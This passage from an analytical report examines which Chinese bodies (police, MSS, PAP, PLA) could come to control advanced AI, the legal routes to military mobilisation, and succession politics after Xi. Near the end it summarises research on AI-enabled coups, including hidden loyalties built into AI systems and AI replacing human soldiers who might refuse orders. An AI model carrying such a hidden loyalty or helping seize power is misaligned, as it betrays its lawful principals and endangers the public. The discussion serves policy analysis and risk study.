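The police, the MSS and the PAP can download the same open-weight models as the army, so their AI differs from the army's mostly in the data it can use.

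| Body | Who commands it | Main armed strength | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police (MPS) | The ministry and local leaders | Lightly armed officers | City cameras, identity records, police reports |
| MSS | The ministry and Party leaders | Little public information | Foreign contacts, results of espionage |
| PAP | The CMC | Armoured personnel carriers, helicopters | Its own operations and the sites it guards |
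| PLA | The CMC | Tanks, aircraft, missiles | Satellites, radar, intercepted signals, its own personnel files |

The PLA has no known routine access to the police platforms, and the police have none to military networks. The separation is probably incomplete. The PAP works beside local police in emergencies and could ask for their camera feeds, and Xi could order any of these databases opened.

Joining the data would still be difficult, because much of the police data belongs to local bureaus, which may record the same person in different ways. The army's own intelligence tools would not solve this, because a model trained to read satellite reports would have no data on whom a general met last week.

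### Why rulers keep rival forces

Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for measures that make it harder for the military to seize power. Quinlivan's 1999 article *Coup-proofing* examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. They relied on groups with special loyalties to them, built armed forces parallel to the regular army, set up several security agencies that watched one another, and paid these forces well. Officers who plotted against such a ruler had to hide from more than one agency and then defeat or win over a second army.

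This protection makes popular unrest harder to manage. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), argues that a ruler cannot fully guard against both coups and unrest. Divided agencies drawn from a narrow group protect better against a coup, but a unified force with members from across society is better at detecting and managing unrest because it gathers more information and shares it. In an interview with the Weatherhead East Asian Institute, Greitens said that fragmented forces have poorer intelligence and tend to use more violence and target it less selectively.

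The loss of information is partly deliberate. Rulers who fear their officers often forbid joint operations and block direct communication between agencies, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt*. Suppose police cameras record three colonels meeting at a restaurant, and army records show that each of their units has drawn twice its usual amount of fuel. Neither fact is alarming alone. A program could connect them in seconds, but only if it had access to both sets of records.

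AI might therefore ease the dilemma Greitens describes. A ruler could keep the armed units divided and combine only their data, in an office that reported directly to him. But the people who ran that office would know everyone's secrets and could hide their own. *Watching the Watchers*, a book on six communist regimes in Cold War Europe, explains that secret police built to control a ruler's rivals can themselves become disloyal. In an H-Diplo/ISSF review, the political scientist Joseph Wright makes a related criticism of Greitens's theory. He argues that security agencies anticipate a ruler's attempts to constrain them and react.

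Researchers also disagree about how well coup-proofing works. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and finds that it gives rulers more time, but that the risk of a coup stays high for as long as they rule.

### Do civilians now watch the generals?

China only partly fits the Middle Eastern pattern. It has several security agencies, but since 2018 it has had no large armed force outside the CMC's command. Xi has relied more on dividing the army's own commands and on uniformed inspectors.

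Saunders raised the possibility that Xi might let the MSS and the police monitor the army, but Xi's known decisions suggest otherwise. The Strategist's *Xi’s latest moves show corruption is still a big military problem* (2025) interprets Zhang Shengmin's promotion to CMC vice chairman as putting the army's political officers under its disciplinary arm, which gave one group of military supervisors power over another. The purge before the promotion also removed Wang Chunning, the PAP's commander, so Xi evidently did not consider the armed police more trustworthy than the army.

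The MSS does have one legitimate reason to take an interest in army officers, which is counter-espionage. China's counter-espionage law gives state security bodies the leading role against foreign spies, while the army's own departments handle their share of the work. If an officer met a foreign agent in a hotel, the MSS might well learn of it first. Such information is much more limited than what the MSS could get from access to the army's communications. Any wider arrangement would probably be secret.

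### A crisis in Beijing

Suppose a Chinese leader suspects that a general who commands troops near Beijing is plotting against him. He needs to find out whether this is true, detain the general if it is, and hold the capital if the detention fails.

The police have the best sensors outside the barracks. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's 2025 accounts, *2025年度部门决算（公开）*, list monitoring threats to political security among the bureau's duties. Its cameras could show where the general's car went, and phone data could show who was nearby. The MSS could check for foreign contacts. But neither agency would normally see orders on a military network or hear a conversation inside the base. The leader would need the army's own inspectors and security staff for that, and some of them might be the general's friends.

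Detaining the general would take a few loyal armed people. The leader could summon him to a meeting and have guards waiting, much as Mao's successors did with their rivals in 1976. The obvious choice would be the Central Guard Bureau, which protects the top leaders. Its members are military personnel, but it works for the Party's General Office. AI would help the leader decide when to act, but the arrest itself would depend on the guards' loyalty.

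If the general's troops moved first, an armoured column 100 kilometres away, travelling at 40 kilometres per hour, would take two and a half hours to arrive. Police cameras on the roads could reveal it almost at once, unless the troops had cut the cameras' power or connections. The police could then block roads and the PAP could defend government compounds, but neither has the tanks, artillery and aircraft to defeat a large army unit. The leader would have to use those hours to find other soldiers willing to fight. In 1989, too, the leadership turned to the army after the armed police had performed poorly.

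The PAP might also hesitate. In a major disaster or terrorist incident that seriously threatens public safety, the 2020 law lets it act while still reporting to its superiors, but Wuthnow finds the law vague about when this applies. A commander who didn't know who was in charge of the CMC might wait for orders even if nobody could give them.

### Does AI favour the police over the soldiers?

The best argument that the internal security forces hold a rival source of AI power is that a plot has to stay secret until the plotters are ready to use force. Conspirators need to meet, sound out other officers and move money, and each step leaves records that AI makes easier to search. A ruler who can arrest the officers early doesn't need to fight their troops later. On this view, the police and the MSS could gain power over the army without acquiring heavy weapons.

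But this works only if the police can collect the right records. They mostly cannot monitor officers who plot on a base and use military networks, and a better model cannot search records they haven't collected. The police would gain much more from access to the army's communications than from a new version of DeepSeek.

Police data is much less useful once soldiers are willing to fight, because soldiers can occupy a data centre even if they can't operate it. Large numbers of cheap armed drones might eventually let a lighter force stop tanks. In China, however, the PAP would be the internal security force most likely to receive them, and the CMC would decide whether it did. AI therefore probably makes a coup harder to organise without giving the civilian ministries a way to defeat one.

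The ministries are also poor substitutes for the PLA in a bid for dominance. The MSS can steal secrets, and the MPS has signed at least 205 security cooperation agreements with up to 74 countries, according to Greitens and colleagues, but neither can blockade an island or destroy a satellite. They are better placed to limit what the army does with AI that companies hold. In August 2026 the MPS's new inspection rules explicitly extended to companies' data processing and algorithms, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026). If Xi wanted someone other than a general to guard a frontier model's weights, the MPS and the MSS would be obvious candidates. A military unit might then have to get past them to use the model.

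## By what routes could advanced AI pass into military hands?

Companies hold the weights of China's best AI models, and civilian agencies supervise those companies. Apart from a seizure during a leadership crisis, this could change in the PLA's favour in five ways. The state could openly take over a leading laboratory, or start its own project under military managers. The PLA could build a model in secret. In a war or emergency, the authorities could mobilise companies and their computers. Or the PLA could gradually become such an important customer that a laboratory came to depend on its business. This last route is the most likely, but it would mostly let the PLA use AI that others hold.

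### The precedent of the bomb

China has run a crash programme for a strategic technology before. Mao Zedong and other Party leaders decided in January 1955 to develop nuclear weapons. An industrial ministry under the State Council produced the nuclear material and designed the bomb, while an academy under the defence ministry designed the missiles. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, a vice premier, oversaw much of the science. From 1958 he headed both the civilian and military science commissions, so he could move people and money between the two sides with little negotiation.

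The Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1959 and 1960, during a famine in China. Some Chinese leaders wanted to slow the work down, but Nie argued for continuing. In November 1962 the Party created a special commission made up of Premier Zhou Enlai, who led it, seven vice premiers, including Nie, and seven officials of ministerial rank. The commission could make any ministry or province supply what the programme needed. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970.

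The army ran the test site, and in 1966 it set up a missile force to operate the weapons. Generals sat on the special commission, but the premier chaired it. The PLA therefore came to hold the weapons without having controlled the programme that produced them. The military took control of the nuclear and missile ministries in 1967, after the Cultural Revolution had thrown them into disorder.

China could easily create a similar commission for AI, and the Central Science and Technology Commission already exists. Finding an officer like Nie would be harder, because no serving officer is known to have comparable authority over civilian science.

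The race for AGI differs from the race for the atomic bomb in several ways that matter for military control, although MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* notes that some people compare the two. In the 1960s the state assigned scientists to their jobs and could send them to a remote plateau for years. AI engineers can change employers or found a company, and although officials can stop them from going abroad, they can't force them to come up with good ideas. AI chips also have thousands of customers, whereas a plant that enriched uranium for bombs had only one. Those customers' purchases help fund the next generation of chips, so an army that took most of the supply would weaken the industry it depended on.

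China kept its bomb designs secret, but its AI developers publish their models' weights, and outside programmers help improve the models. A military project would have to give up this openness to gain a lead. A bomb also stays useful for decades, while laboratories replace their AI models within months. Capturing one model would therefore not be enough, and the PLA would need to control a working laboratory to keep its lead.

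### What the law can compel

Under the defence law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on mobilisation and the president declares it. In a state of war, the Congress allows the state to pool "human, material, and financial resources", and governments must compensate owners for direct losses from requisition.

The details are in the National Defence Mobilisation Law. The legislature adopted a revised version on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), it includes a new provision on developing mobilisation capabilities "in emerging fields". The clearest guide to how mobilisation would work is the April draft, the National People's Congress' *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), which is two articles shorter than the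 final law and does not mention AI by name. Under the draft:

- If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the CMC can take mobilisation measures at once and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.
- Suppliers of technology, data and software must put military research, production and maintenance ahead of other customers.
- A military unit that wants civilian property must ask for it. A government at county level or above then requisitions the property, gives the owner a receipt and arranges its return.
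- Telecoms and network-security companies must form specialist teams. Military bodies command the teams that support combat, and local governments command those that help with disaster relief or public order.
- Companies that refuse can face fines, and the authorities can force them to comply.

The draft defines the civilian resources that governments may requisition as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods. This clearly covers a data centre, but it may not cover a file of model weights, because the definition leaves out data and software, which the articles on military production include. The omission could matter less in practice, since few companies would go to court over it in wartime. The government could return a data centre after the crisis, but the army might keep a copy of the weights.

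The final law also provides for "expropriation", according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. In Chinese law, expropriation transfers ownership, whereas requisition is temporary use. The Institute for the Study of War, which noticed the change, thinks Beijing could also invoke the law short of war. That is probably right, but the 2010 version already required only a threat to sovereignty or security, according to the Library of Congress (2010). The revision adds threats to "development interests", which could cover a foreign chip embargo.

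Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) goes further, concluding that no meaningful legal barrier now separates Chinese companies' data from the military. Datenna sells screening of Chinese companies, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The relevant article in the April draft is a single sentence that requires the state to set up a data service for mobilisation. The scope of the power will depend largely on supporting rules that officials have yet to write.

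The National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives the army's intelligence bodies a more direct claim on civilian help in peacetime. It requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. The MSS and the police can make the same requests, and people who obstruct any of these bodies risk prosecution or up to 15 days' detention. A military intelligence unit could therefore ask a laboratory to help find flaws in foreign software, and the laboratory could not tell anyone. The duty covers only intelligence work, so the unit could not use it to take over the laboratory or decide which model it trains next.

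### An open takeover

The most detailed discussion of whether Beijing would nationalise its AI laboratories is The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from 2026. It argues that Beijing has less need to seize a laboratory than outsiders assume, because it can already influence companies through licensing, purchasing, data rules and access to computing power. The essay calls this "state steering". It lists five developments that might lead to harsher measures:

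- an indispensable laboratory resists the state's guidance;
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident;
- there is a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan;
- American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still relies on companies with other priorities;
- Chinese laboratories move their computing beyond the state's control, for example to foreign clouds.

Even then, the essay expects Beijing to begin with tighter licences, compulsory government access and partnerships with state companies, none of which would put the army in charge. If the state did take ownership, the obvious holder of the weights and chips would be a state company or national laboratory. It would take orders from the Party and the State Council, and the PLA would still have to ask for what it wanted.

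The American trigger is the most debatable of the five. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) finds that China's leaders have tended to favour growth when they felt technologically vulnerable and to tighten control when they felt strong. If that pattern holds, an American breakthrough might lead Beijing to give its laboratories more money and freedom. But the pattern comes from years when AI was mainly an economic and ideological matter, and a military threat might have the opposite effect.

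DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised about 50 billion yuan in June 2026, is good evidence against an imminent takeover. There had been speculation that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, which a source said would keep him in charge of the company's direction (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). If Beijing had wanted control of DeepSeek, the round would have been a cheap opportunity to buy some.

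Even so, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the company's funding round of nearly $16 billion. In The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the national AI fund invests to make companies' products fit the wider industry, for example by getting DeepSeek's models to run well on Huawei's chips. Investment of this kind gives economic officials, rather than the military, a way to shape those products.

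Signs of a takeover would include the Party choosing a company's chief executive, the state holding a majority of its shares, or the company ceasing to publish its model weights without explaining why. A *military* takeover would also require officers in management or staff being transferred to a military institute.

### A state project under military managers

Xi might start a state project if he concluded that AGI was close and that competing companies were wasting scarce chips. Chinese laboratories want AGI of some kind but know they are severely short of resources, according to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026). A project that pooled their chips could train a larger model than any single laboratory could. A national laboratory would probably hold the weights, and a commission like Zhou's would direct the laboratory. The PLA would get real control only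 if its officers also ran the laboratory day to day.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI is already one of the Party's top priorities. It traces the goal from a 2017 plan that mentioned general AI to the AI Plus plan of August 2025. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020, and Shanghai launched an AGI programme in 2025. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The article describes these efforts as part of a "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products.

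The argument depends heavily on how one reads the Chinese terms. The article acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term AGI. It treats an industry ministry meeting about "general large models" as evidence of an AGI strategy, although the phrase can mean general-purpose models such as today's chatbots. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan disagreed with the emphasis on AGI. In Chan's view, DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, but policymakers and the industry as a whole are more focused on several other AI races.

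The Jamestown article argues that China's leaders want both AGI and wider use of ordinary AI. Even if it is right, it is weak evidence for a military route, because nearly all the bodies it names are civilian ministries, cities, universities and companies. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that state-backed organisations in Wuhan are using a "social simulator" in the hope that their AI will develop into AGI, but nearly all of these organisations are civilian too.

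The strongest sign of a project like the one in the 1960s would be a new commission with a senior officer in its working office. Other signs would be orders for companies to hand over chips, and several well-known researchers disappearing from conferences and publications at about the same time.

### A secret military programme

Xi might prefer a secret programme if he distrusted the companies or wanted to avoid provoking the United States into a faster race. A military institute such as the National University of Defense Technology would hold the model weights and the computers, and the CMC would give the orders. This route would give the military the most complete possession of advanced AI and would be the hardest for outsiders to detect.

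In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that such a programme might be housed in a military command complex that China is building southwest of Beijing. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that it has a lake that could provide cooling, an excuse for heavy security and room for a huge data centre. But he says his preliminary review, which he describes as non-specialist, found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there.

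The suggestion is therefore speculation. A wartime headquarters would be expected to have a large site, tight security and deep foundations, so none of these features points to AI in particular. The site is also not an obvious place to train models. China has built data-centre clusters in eight national hubs, and some of them, such as the one in Inner Mongolia, have more space and are further from the capital's crowded power grid.

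Electricity use would probably be the best clue to a hidden PLA project to build advanced AI. An advanced AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024 would need about three megawatts, which a large base could easily hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, along with substations and cooling equipment that satellites could see. The PLA could therefore build a model that would have been good two years ago in secret much more easily than it could build the best model now.

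The army's purchases are also evidence against the existence of a secret frontier model, since its units keep asking for DeepSeek and Qwen. Signs that one exists would include large unexplained purchases of chips or electrical transformers, and AI engineers who leave private laboratories for military institutes and stop publishing.

### Wartime or emergency mobilisation

A war or blockade over Taiwan is the most likely trigger for mobilisation, but China's mobilisation system is also meant for emergencies other than war (Thorne 2024, *China's National Defense Mobilization System*). If the PLA were preparing a blockade and needed far more computing power to analyse satellite images, the State Council and the CMC could ask the legislature's Standing Committee to approve a partial mobilisation. The PLA could then ask for half of a commercial data centre in Hangzhou, and the city government would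 requisition it. The company's engineers would probably keep the machines running, because soldiers would need months to learn how, but military work would come first.

The PLA would get priority access to the computers, and perhaps a copy of an unreleased model. It would command the specialist teams supporting combat, while the State Council and the CMC would jointly decide on wider measures. This would bring the PLA closer to holding advanced AI than it is now. The draft law treats requisition as temporary, but expropriation could make the transfer permanent.

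In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman argues that the April draft makes AI companies directly accountable to wartime planning and turns models such as Kimi K3 into assets the state can mobilise. This fairly describes the state's legal position, but it is less clear that the system would work. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that China's drone industry, which has about 70 percent of the world's production capacity, could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime needs. Domino Theory attributes most of the shortfall to the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms. Drones are also a simpler case than AI, because a factory can make more of a proven design, whereas a laboratory under military orders still has to work out how to improve its model.

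Preparations for mobilisation would be visible before it began. Officials already survey the civilian resources they could use in a war. This route would look more serious if they began to count AI chips, rehearse the transfer of cloud computing to military work or enrol laboratory engineers in reserve units.

### The army as a main customer

The PLA could also gain influence without anyone deciding that it should. A laboratory that ran short of investors or lost its foreign customers might accept a large military contract, then build a secure version of its model, then hire staff with security clearances. After a few years, the military might provide so much of the laboratory's income that officers could influence what it trained next, even though the laboratory still held the weights, employed the engineers and had its own managers giving the orders.

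Cooperation between AI laboratories and the military is further along in the United States. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has embedded engineers in the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, and clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026 over who should define acceptable military use of its models. A Chinese laboratory would be much less likely to win such a dispute. The essay also says there is no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in the military industry. The visits by Cyberspace Force personnel to Zhipu suggest some involvement, but they don't contradict this.

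The PLA's known AI contracts are still small. DeepSeek's first funding round was worth about $7.4 billion, roughly 14 times the recorded value of the PLA AI contracts that CSET found for 2023 and 2024. Secret contracts could narrow the gap, but they would have to be very large to make the PLA one of DeepSeek's main customers. Smaller laboratories would be more vulnerable to becoming dependent on the PLA, especially if export controls reduced their business abroad. Signs of growing military influence would be repeated direct contracts with a model developer, military versions of models that the public cannot download, and retired officers on company boards.

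### Which route is most likely?

This ranking covers roughly the next five years and is a matter of judgment.

| Rank | Route | Who would hold the weights and chips | Who would give the orders | What the PLA would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradual dependence | The company | The company's managers | Use, later some shaping |
| 2 | Mobilisation | The company, with military priority or requisition | State Council and CMC | Use, possibly temporary holding |
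| 3 | State project with military managers | A national laboratory | A Party commission | Shaping, or shared holding |
| 4 | Secret programme at the frontier | A military institute | The CMC | Holding |
| 5 | Open takeover by the army | A military institute or a laboratory under officers | The CMC | Holding |

Gradual dependence ranks first because it has already begun on a small scale and requires no decision by Xi. Mobilisation ranks second because it depends on a crisis that may never happen, though it would be close to certain in a long war over Taiwan. A state project ranks third. China has done something similar before and has the civilian institutions for it, but it would require a change of policy, and Xi would have good reasons to put civilians in charge.

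A secret programme of some size is quite likely, but it is unlikely to match the best private laboratories because it would need the chips and engineers they compete for. An open takeover by the army ranks last because the state has easier ways to get what it wants and, if those failed, could give the laboratory to a civilian body. The secret route's rank is the least certain because the evidence about it is the weakest.

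The routes can also combine. A laboratory that had worked for the PLA for years would already have a secure copy of its model, cleared staff and connections to military networks. In a crisis, the PLA could take over that laboratory much faster than it could take over a company it had never dealt with.

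## Could the army decide who succeeds Xi Jinping?

Xi is the only person who commands both the army and the officials who supervise China's AI companies, so his successor will take over from him in deciding who holds the best models. A successor whom generals put in power could reward them with access to AI.

An army can play three roles in a succession. It is a kingmaker when its commanders choose between rival politicians who know they need military support. It is a tool when it carries out a decision politicians have made, for example by arresting someone. It is a bystander when it stays in barracks and accepts the result. The first two roles can overlap, since a general who agrees to arrest one of two contenders has in effect chosen the other.

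### Lin Biao and the Gang of Four

The PLA came closest to ruling China during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign Mao began in 1966 against much of his own party. When the civilian administration collapsed, Mao sent in the army, and officers took over provinces, ministries and factories. In 1969 the Party wrote into its constitution that Lin Biao, the defence minister, would succeed Mao. Soldiers took nearly half the seats on the new Central Committee.

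None of this saved Lin when Mao turned against him. Mao replaced the leaders of the Beijing Military Region and toured the south to win over regional commanders. In September 1971 Lin died when his plane crashed in Mongolia. According to the official account, he was fleeing after a failed plot to kill Mao. His son, an air force officer, had discussed a coup with a few colleagues, but historians disagree about how much Lin knew. Although Lin led the army, no large unit moved to help him.

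Mao died on 9 September 1976. Hua Guofeng, his chosen successor, faced the Gang of Four, a radical group that included Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. On 6 October Hua and several revolutionary veterans, including Marshal Ye Jianying, sent troops from the Central Guard Unit to arrest all four. Shih, reviewing the political scientist Joseph Torigian's book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, writes that the Gang had no plan to replace Hua and expected to share power with him.

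The Gang also had a friend in the army, Ding Sheng, who commanded the Nanjing Military Region in the mid-1970s and wrote in his memoirs that he got on well with two of the Gang's members. Shih asks why the Gang could not defend itself better, and suspects the reason was Wang Dongxing, who controlled the leaders' guards and wanted the Gang gone. A few guards on the spot mattered more than a military region hundreds of kilometres away. Ye was something of a kingmaker, because Hua needed him, but the guards acted for others and most of the army did nothing.

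### The general who refused

In May 1989, while protesters filled Tiananmen Square, Deng Xiaoping decided on martial law at a meeting in his home. Deng chaired the Central Military Commission (CMC) but did not lead the Party. The next day Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, left the hospital to receive orders. A video of Xu's secret trial appeared online in November 2025.

Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), an English transcript, gives Xu's version. His superiors wanted 15,000 of his troops in Beijing by 20 May, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. He asked what "other weapons" meant, and they told him heavy machine guns. Xu objected that this was a political movement, that police should be able to handle it, and that any field troops should wait in the suburbs. He said that good and bad people were mixed together, unlike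 in a battle, where the lines were clear. He thought the unit should carry out the order but was unwilling to take part himself. He then passed the order on by secure telephone.

According to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), Xu also said that the state should issue such an order and that it was inappropriate to do so in the Party's name. This was a more serious accusation, because such a statement would have challenged the principle that the army belongs to the Party. Xu denied saying it and admitted only to suggesting that the Politburo, the State Council and the CMC should discuss the decision, and that the legislature could too. Torigian's *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026) finds Xu's version more likely, because an officer of his rank was unlikely to have disputed the Party's command. Prosecutors also had a political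 reason to play up his mention of the legislature, which some in the Party had hoped would find a peaceful solution.

Torigian adds that the following day Xu's colleagues talked him into leading the troops after all, but his superiors had already decided to remove him. The indictment claims that he never told his superiors he had changed his mind, but both accounts could be true.

After Xu refused, the 38th Group Army set out for Beijing without him. Crowds of residents blocked its way on 20 May. Two weeks later, troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

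Many others shared his doubts. Seven retired generals wrote a letter asking for a peaceful solution, and Torigian writes that most of the Politburo Standing Committee thought martial law was a terrible idea. Zhao Ziyang, the Party's general secretary, refused to enforce it but accepted Deng's right to decide. The army carried out the decision reluctantly, and Deng and other Party elders, not the army, replaced Zhao with Jiang Zemin.

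### Three quiet handovers

Deng gave Jiang the CMC chair in November 1989, although Jiang had never served in the army. Three years later Deng removed Yang Shangkun and his half-brother Yang Baibing, whose influence among officers might have threatened Jiang, and appointed two elderly generals to support him. Hu Jintao had been a CMC vice chairman for three years when he became Party leader in 2002, but Jiang kept the chair for almost two more years. Some army delegates to the legislature complained about having two centres of power, but nobody forced Jiang out. In 2012 Hu handed the Party leadership and the CMC chair together to Xi, who had been a CMC vice chairman since 2010.

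There is no good evidence that the generals picked Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao or Xi Jinping as leader. They had some indirect influence, because a leader with friends in the army could stay on longer or protect his choice of successor.

### Prestige or rules?

Torigian's book compares the struggles after Stalin's death with those after Mao's. Scholars often explained these as victories for reformers in a debate within the party. New Books Network's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* summarises this view as holding that Leninist institutions set rules for choosing leaders, let contenders compete over policy, and kept soldiers and secret police out of the contest.

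Torigian thinks the winners of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao had more personal prestige, used damaging information about their rivals and controlled the people with guns. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suddenly offered liberal policies in 1953, but his colleagues still had him arrested and shot because they could not trust a mass murderer. The Gang of Four's willingness to compromise did not help them either. Hua had the titles, but Deng later displaced him because Deng had the standing of a revolutionary commander. That standing also explains why so many opponents of martial law gave way to Deng in 1989.

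Shih accepts much of this but thinks Torigian dismisses institutions too readily. The Party's hierarchy limited the contest to a handful of people at the top. Chen Xilian, a general who commanded hundreds of thousands of troops in 1976, never tried to become leader because the rule that the Party commands the gun was deeply ingrained. If Shih is right, generals may help to choose a leader but are very unlikely to install one of their own.

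The years after Deng offer a stronger case for rules. In *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Nathan argued that norms increasingly governed Chinese successions. Leaders retired at set ages, served limited terms and handed over power without a purge or a death. But Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and took a third term as Party leader in 2022.

The orderly period was also shorter than it looks. Deng chose both Jiang and Hu, so Xi was the first leader to take over without Deng's backing, and he dismantled the norms within six years. That single handover is weak evidence that rules could settle a succession. Torigian's account is therefore probably the better guide to the next succession, though no living Chinese politician has the prestige that Deng had in 1989.

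### Before the 2027 congress

The Party will hold its next congress in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74. Most observers expect him to take a fourth term. *What Zhang Youxia's Purge Could Mean for China's 21st Party Congress* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, lists other possibilities. For example, Xi could name a successor to take over in 2032, or hand over his other posts and stay on only as CMC chair, as Jiang did.

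Xi has no visible heir. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) quotes a Spanish China specialist who thinks Ding Xuexiang, the 64-year-old vice premier, is worth watching but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him. On 24 November the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Party chief of Shanghai (Xinhua, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). Yang (2026) notes in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* that some observers had seen Chen as a possible successor. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, counts Chen as the fourth member of the current Politburo to fall and says that nobody outside knows why, so concluding that Xi was removing an heir would be a guess.

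Xi has good reason to delay naming a successor, because officials would start to court that person. But waiting means nobody gets practice in commanding the army. Hu and Xi both served as civilian vice chairmen of the CMC before leading it, and no civilian has held that post since 2012. The only vice chairman is a general, Zhang Shengmin. According to Wu, his election to the Politburo in October restored the army's only seat there. The Asia Society thinks Xi may delay most senior military promotions until the congress, after which the new Central Committee will choose a new CMC.

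### Do the purges make generals less likely to decide?

RSIS argues that Xi removed Zhang Youxia partly to keep control of a future handover. Zhang was older than Xi, had fought in a war and had a following, so he could have questioned Xi's choice of heir or brought together people who preferred someone else. The officers who replace the purged generals will be younger, will owe their careers to Xi and will not be his equals. There is no direct evidence that Xi had this motive, but whatever his reason, generals who barely know each other and assume that inspectors are listening can't easily agree on a candidate.

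The contrary argument is that the army gains the power to choose a leader when civilians are divided, and the purges have not reduced those divisions. Any successor will be weaker than Xi and may have to offer the army something in return for its support, as Saunders also expects. The purges also removed the generals who could have spoken for the whole army. In 1976 Ye could assure Hua that other commanders would accept the arrests. Today a contender would have to approach several nervous theatre commanders separately, and one of them might back a different side. Many officers also have a personal stake in the result, because the next leader could end the investigations or extend them to their friends.

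Which argument is right depends on how Xi leaves. If he lives to supervise a planned handover, the purges make military interference much less likely. If he dies suddenly, the army would probably still be too divided to unite behind a choice of leader, but a few officers could matter more than any general has since 1976.

### What AI would change

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove an old safeguard against coups, the need for many people to cooperate. They identify three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to obey its lawful owners. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than any other at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Their argument is about advanced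 AI in general, and much of it concerns democracies, so it needs some changes to fit a party army.

The first danger is the most relevant to Xu's case. Torigian asks whether Chinese troops would readily kill for Xi, who lacks the authority of Mao or Deng. Armed machines would make that question less important. The 1989 operation depended on thousands of soldiers, and residents surrounded them in the streets and argued with them. If one operator could direct the 80 aircraft that a PLA unit wants to control at once, 20 operators could direct 1,600 armed drones. A leader would need to be sure of the loyalty of those 20 and of the technicians who arm and fuel the aircraft. Xu could refuse because his superiors needed a commander, but a drone would carry out its orders unless its designers had programmed it to reject some of them.

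No public evidence suggests that the PLA has machines that could control a city of 22 million people. For now, AI would affect who can give orders more than who carries them out. Command networks check identities and permissions before they accept an order. A system that accepted launch orders only with Xi's personal key would be useless after his death. If it accepted orders from whoever held the post of chairman, someone would have to record in the system who that was. In either case, the network's administrators, most of them probably in the Information Support Force, could lock out a commander or authorize someone with no right to command.

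Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend designing military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. In China, this would raise the question of whose approval makes an order legitimate, the same question that got Xu into trouble. The Party constitution provides an answer only while there is a chairman.

Hidden loyalties in its AI models are a real risk for the PLA because it adapts models that others built, often through small contractors, and tests them poorly. Generals gaining sole access to superior AI is less of a concern because the best models belong to companies. A civilian leader with authority over one of those companies might be better able to gain such access.

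AI surveillance makes plots harder to organise, but it mostly protects whoever receives the results. The plotters against the Gang of Four in 1976 had four weeks to prepare. A modern monitoring system might have exposed them if the Gang had received its reports, but not if the reports had gone to Wang Dongxing, who was one of the plotters.

### The first days after a sudden death

Suppose Xi dies of a stroke one night in spring 2027. The first to know would probably be his doctors, his guards and Cai Qi, whose General Office manages the leaders' security and communications. They could keep the news secret for some hours.

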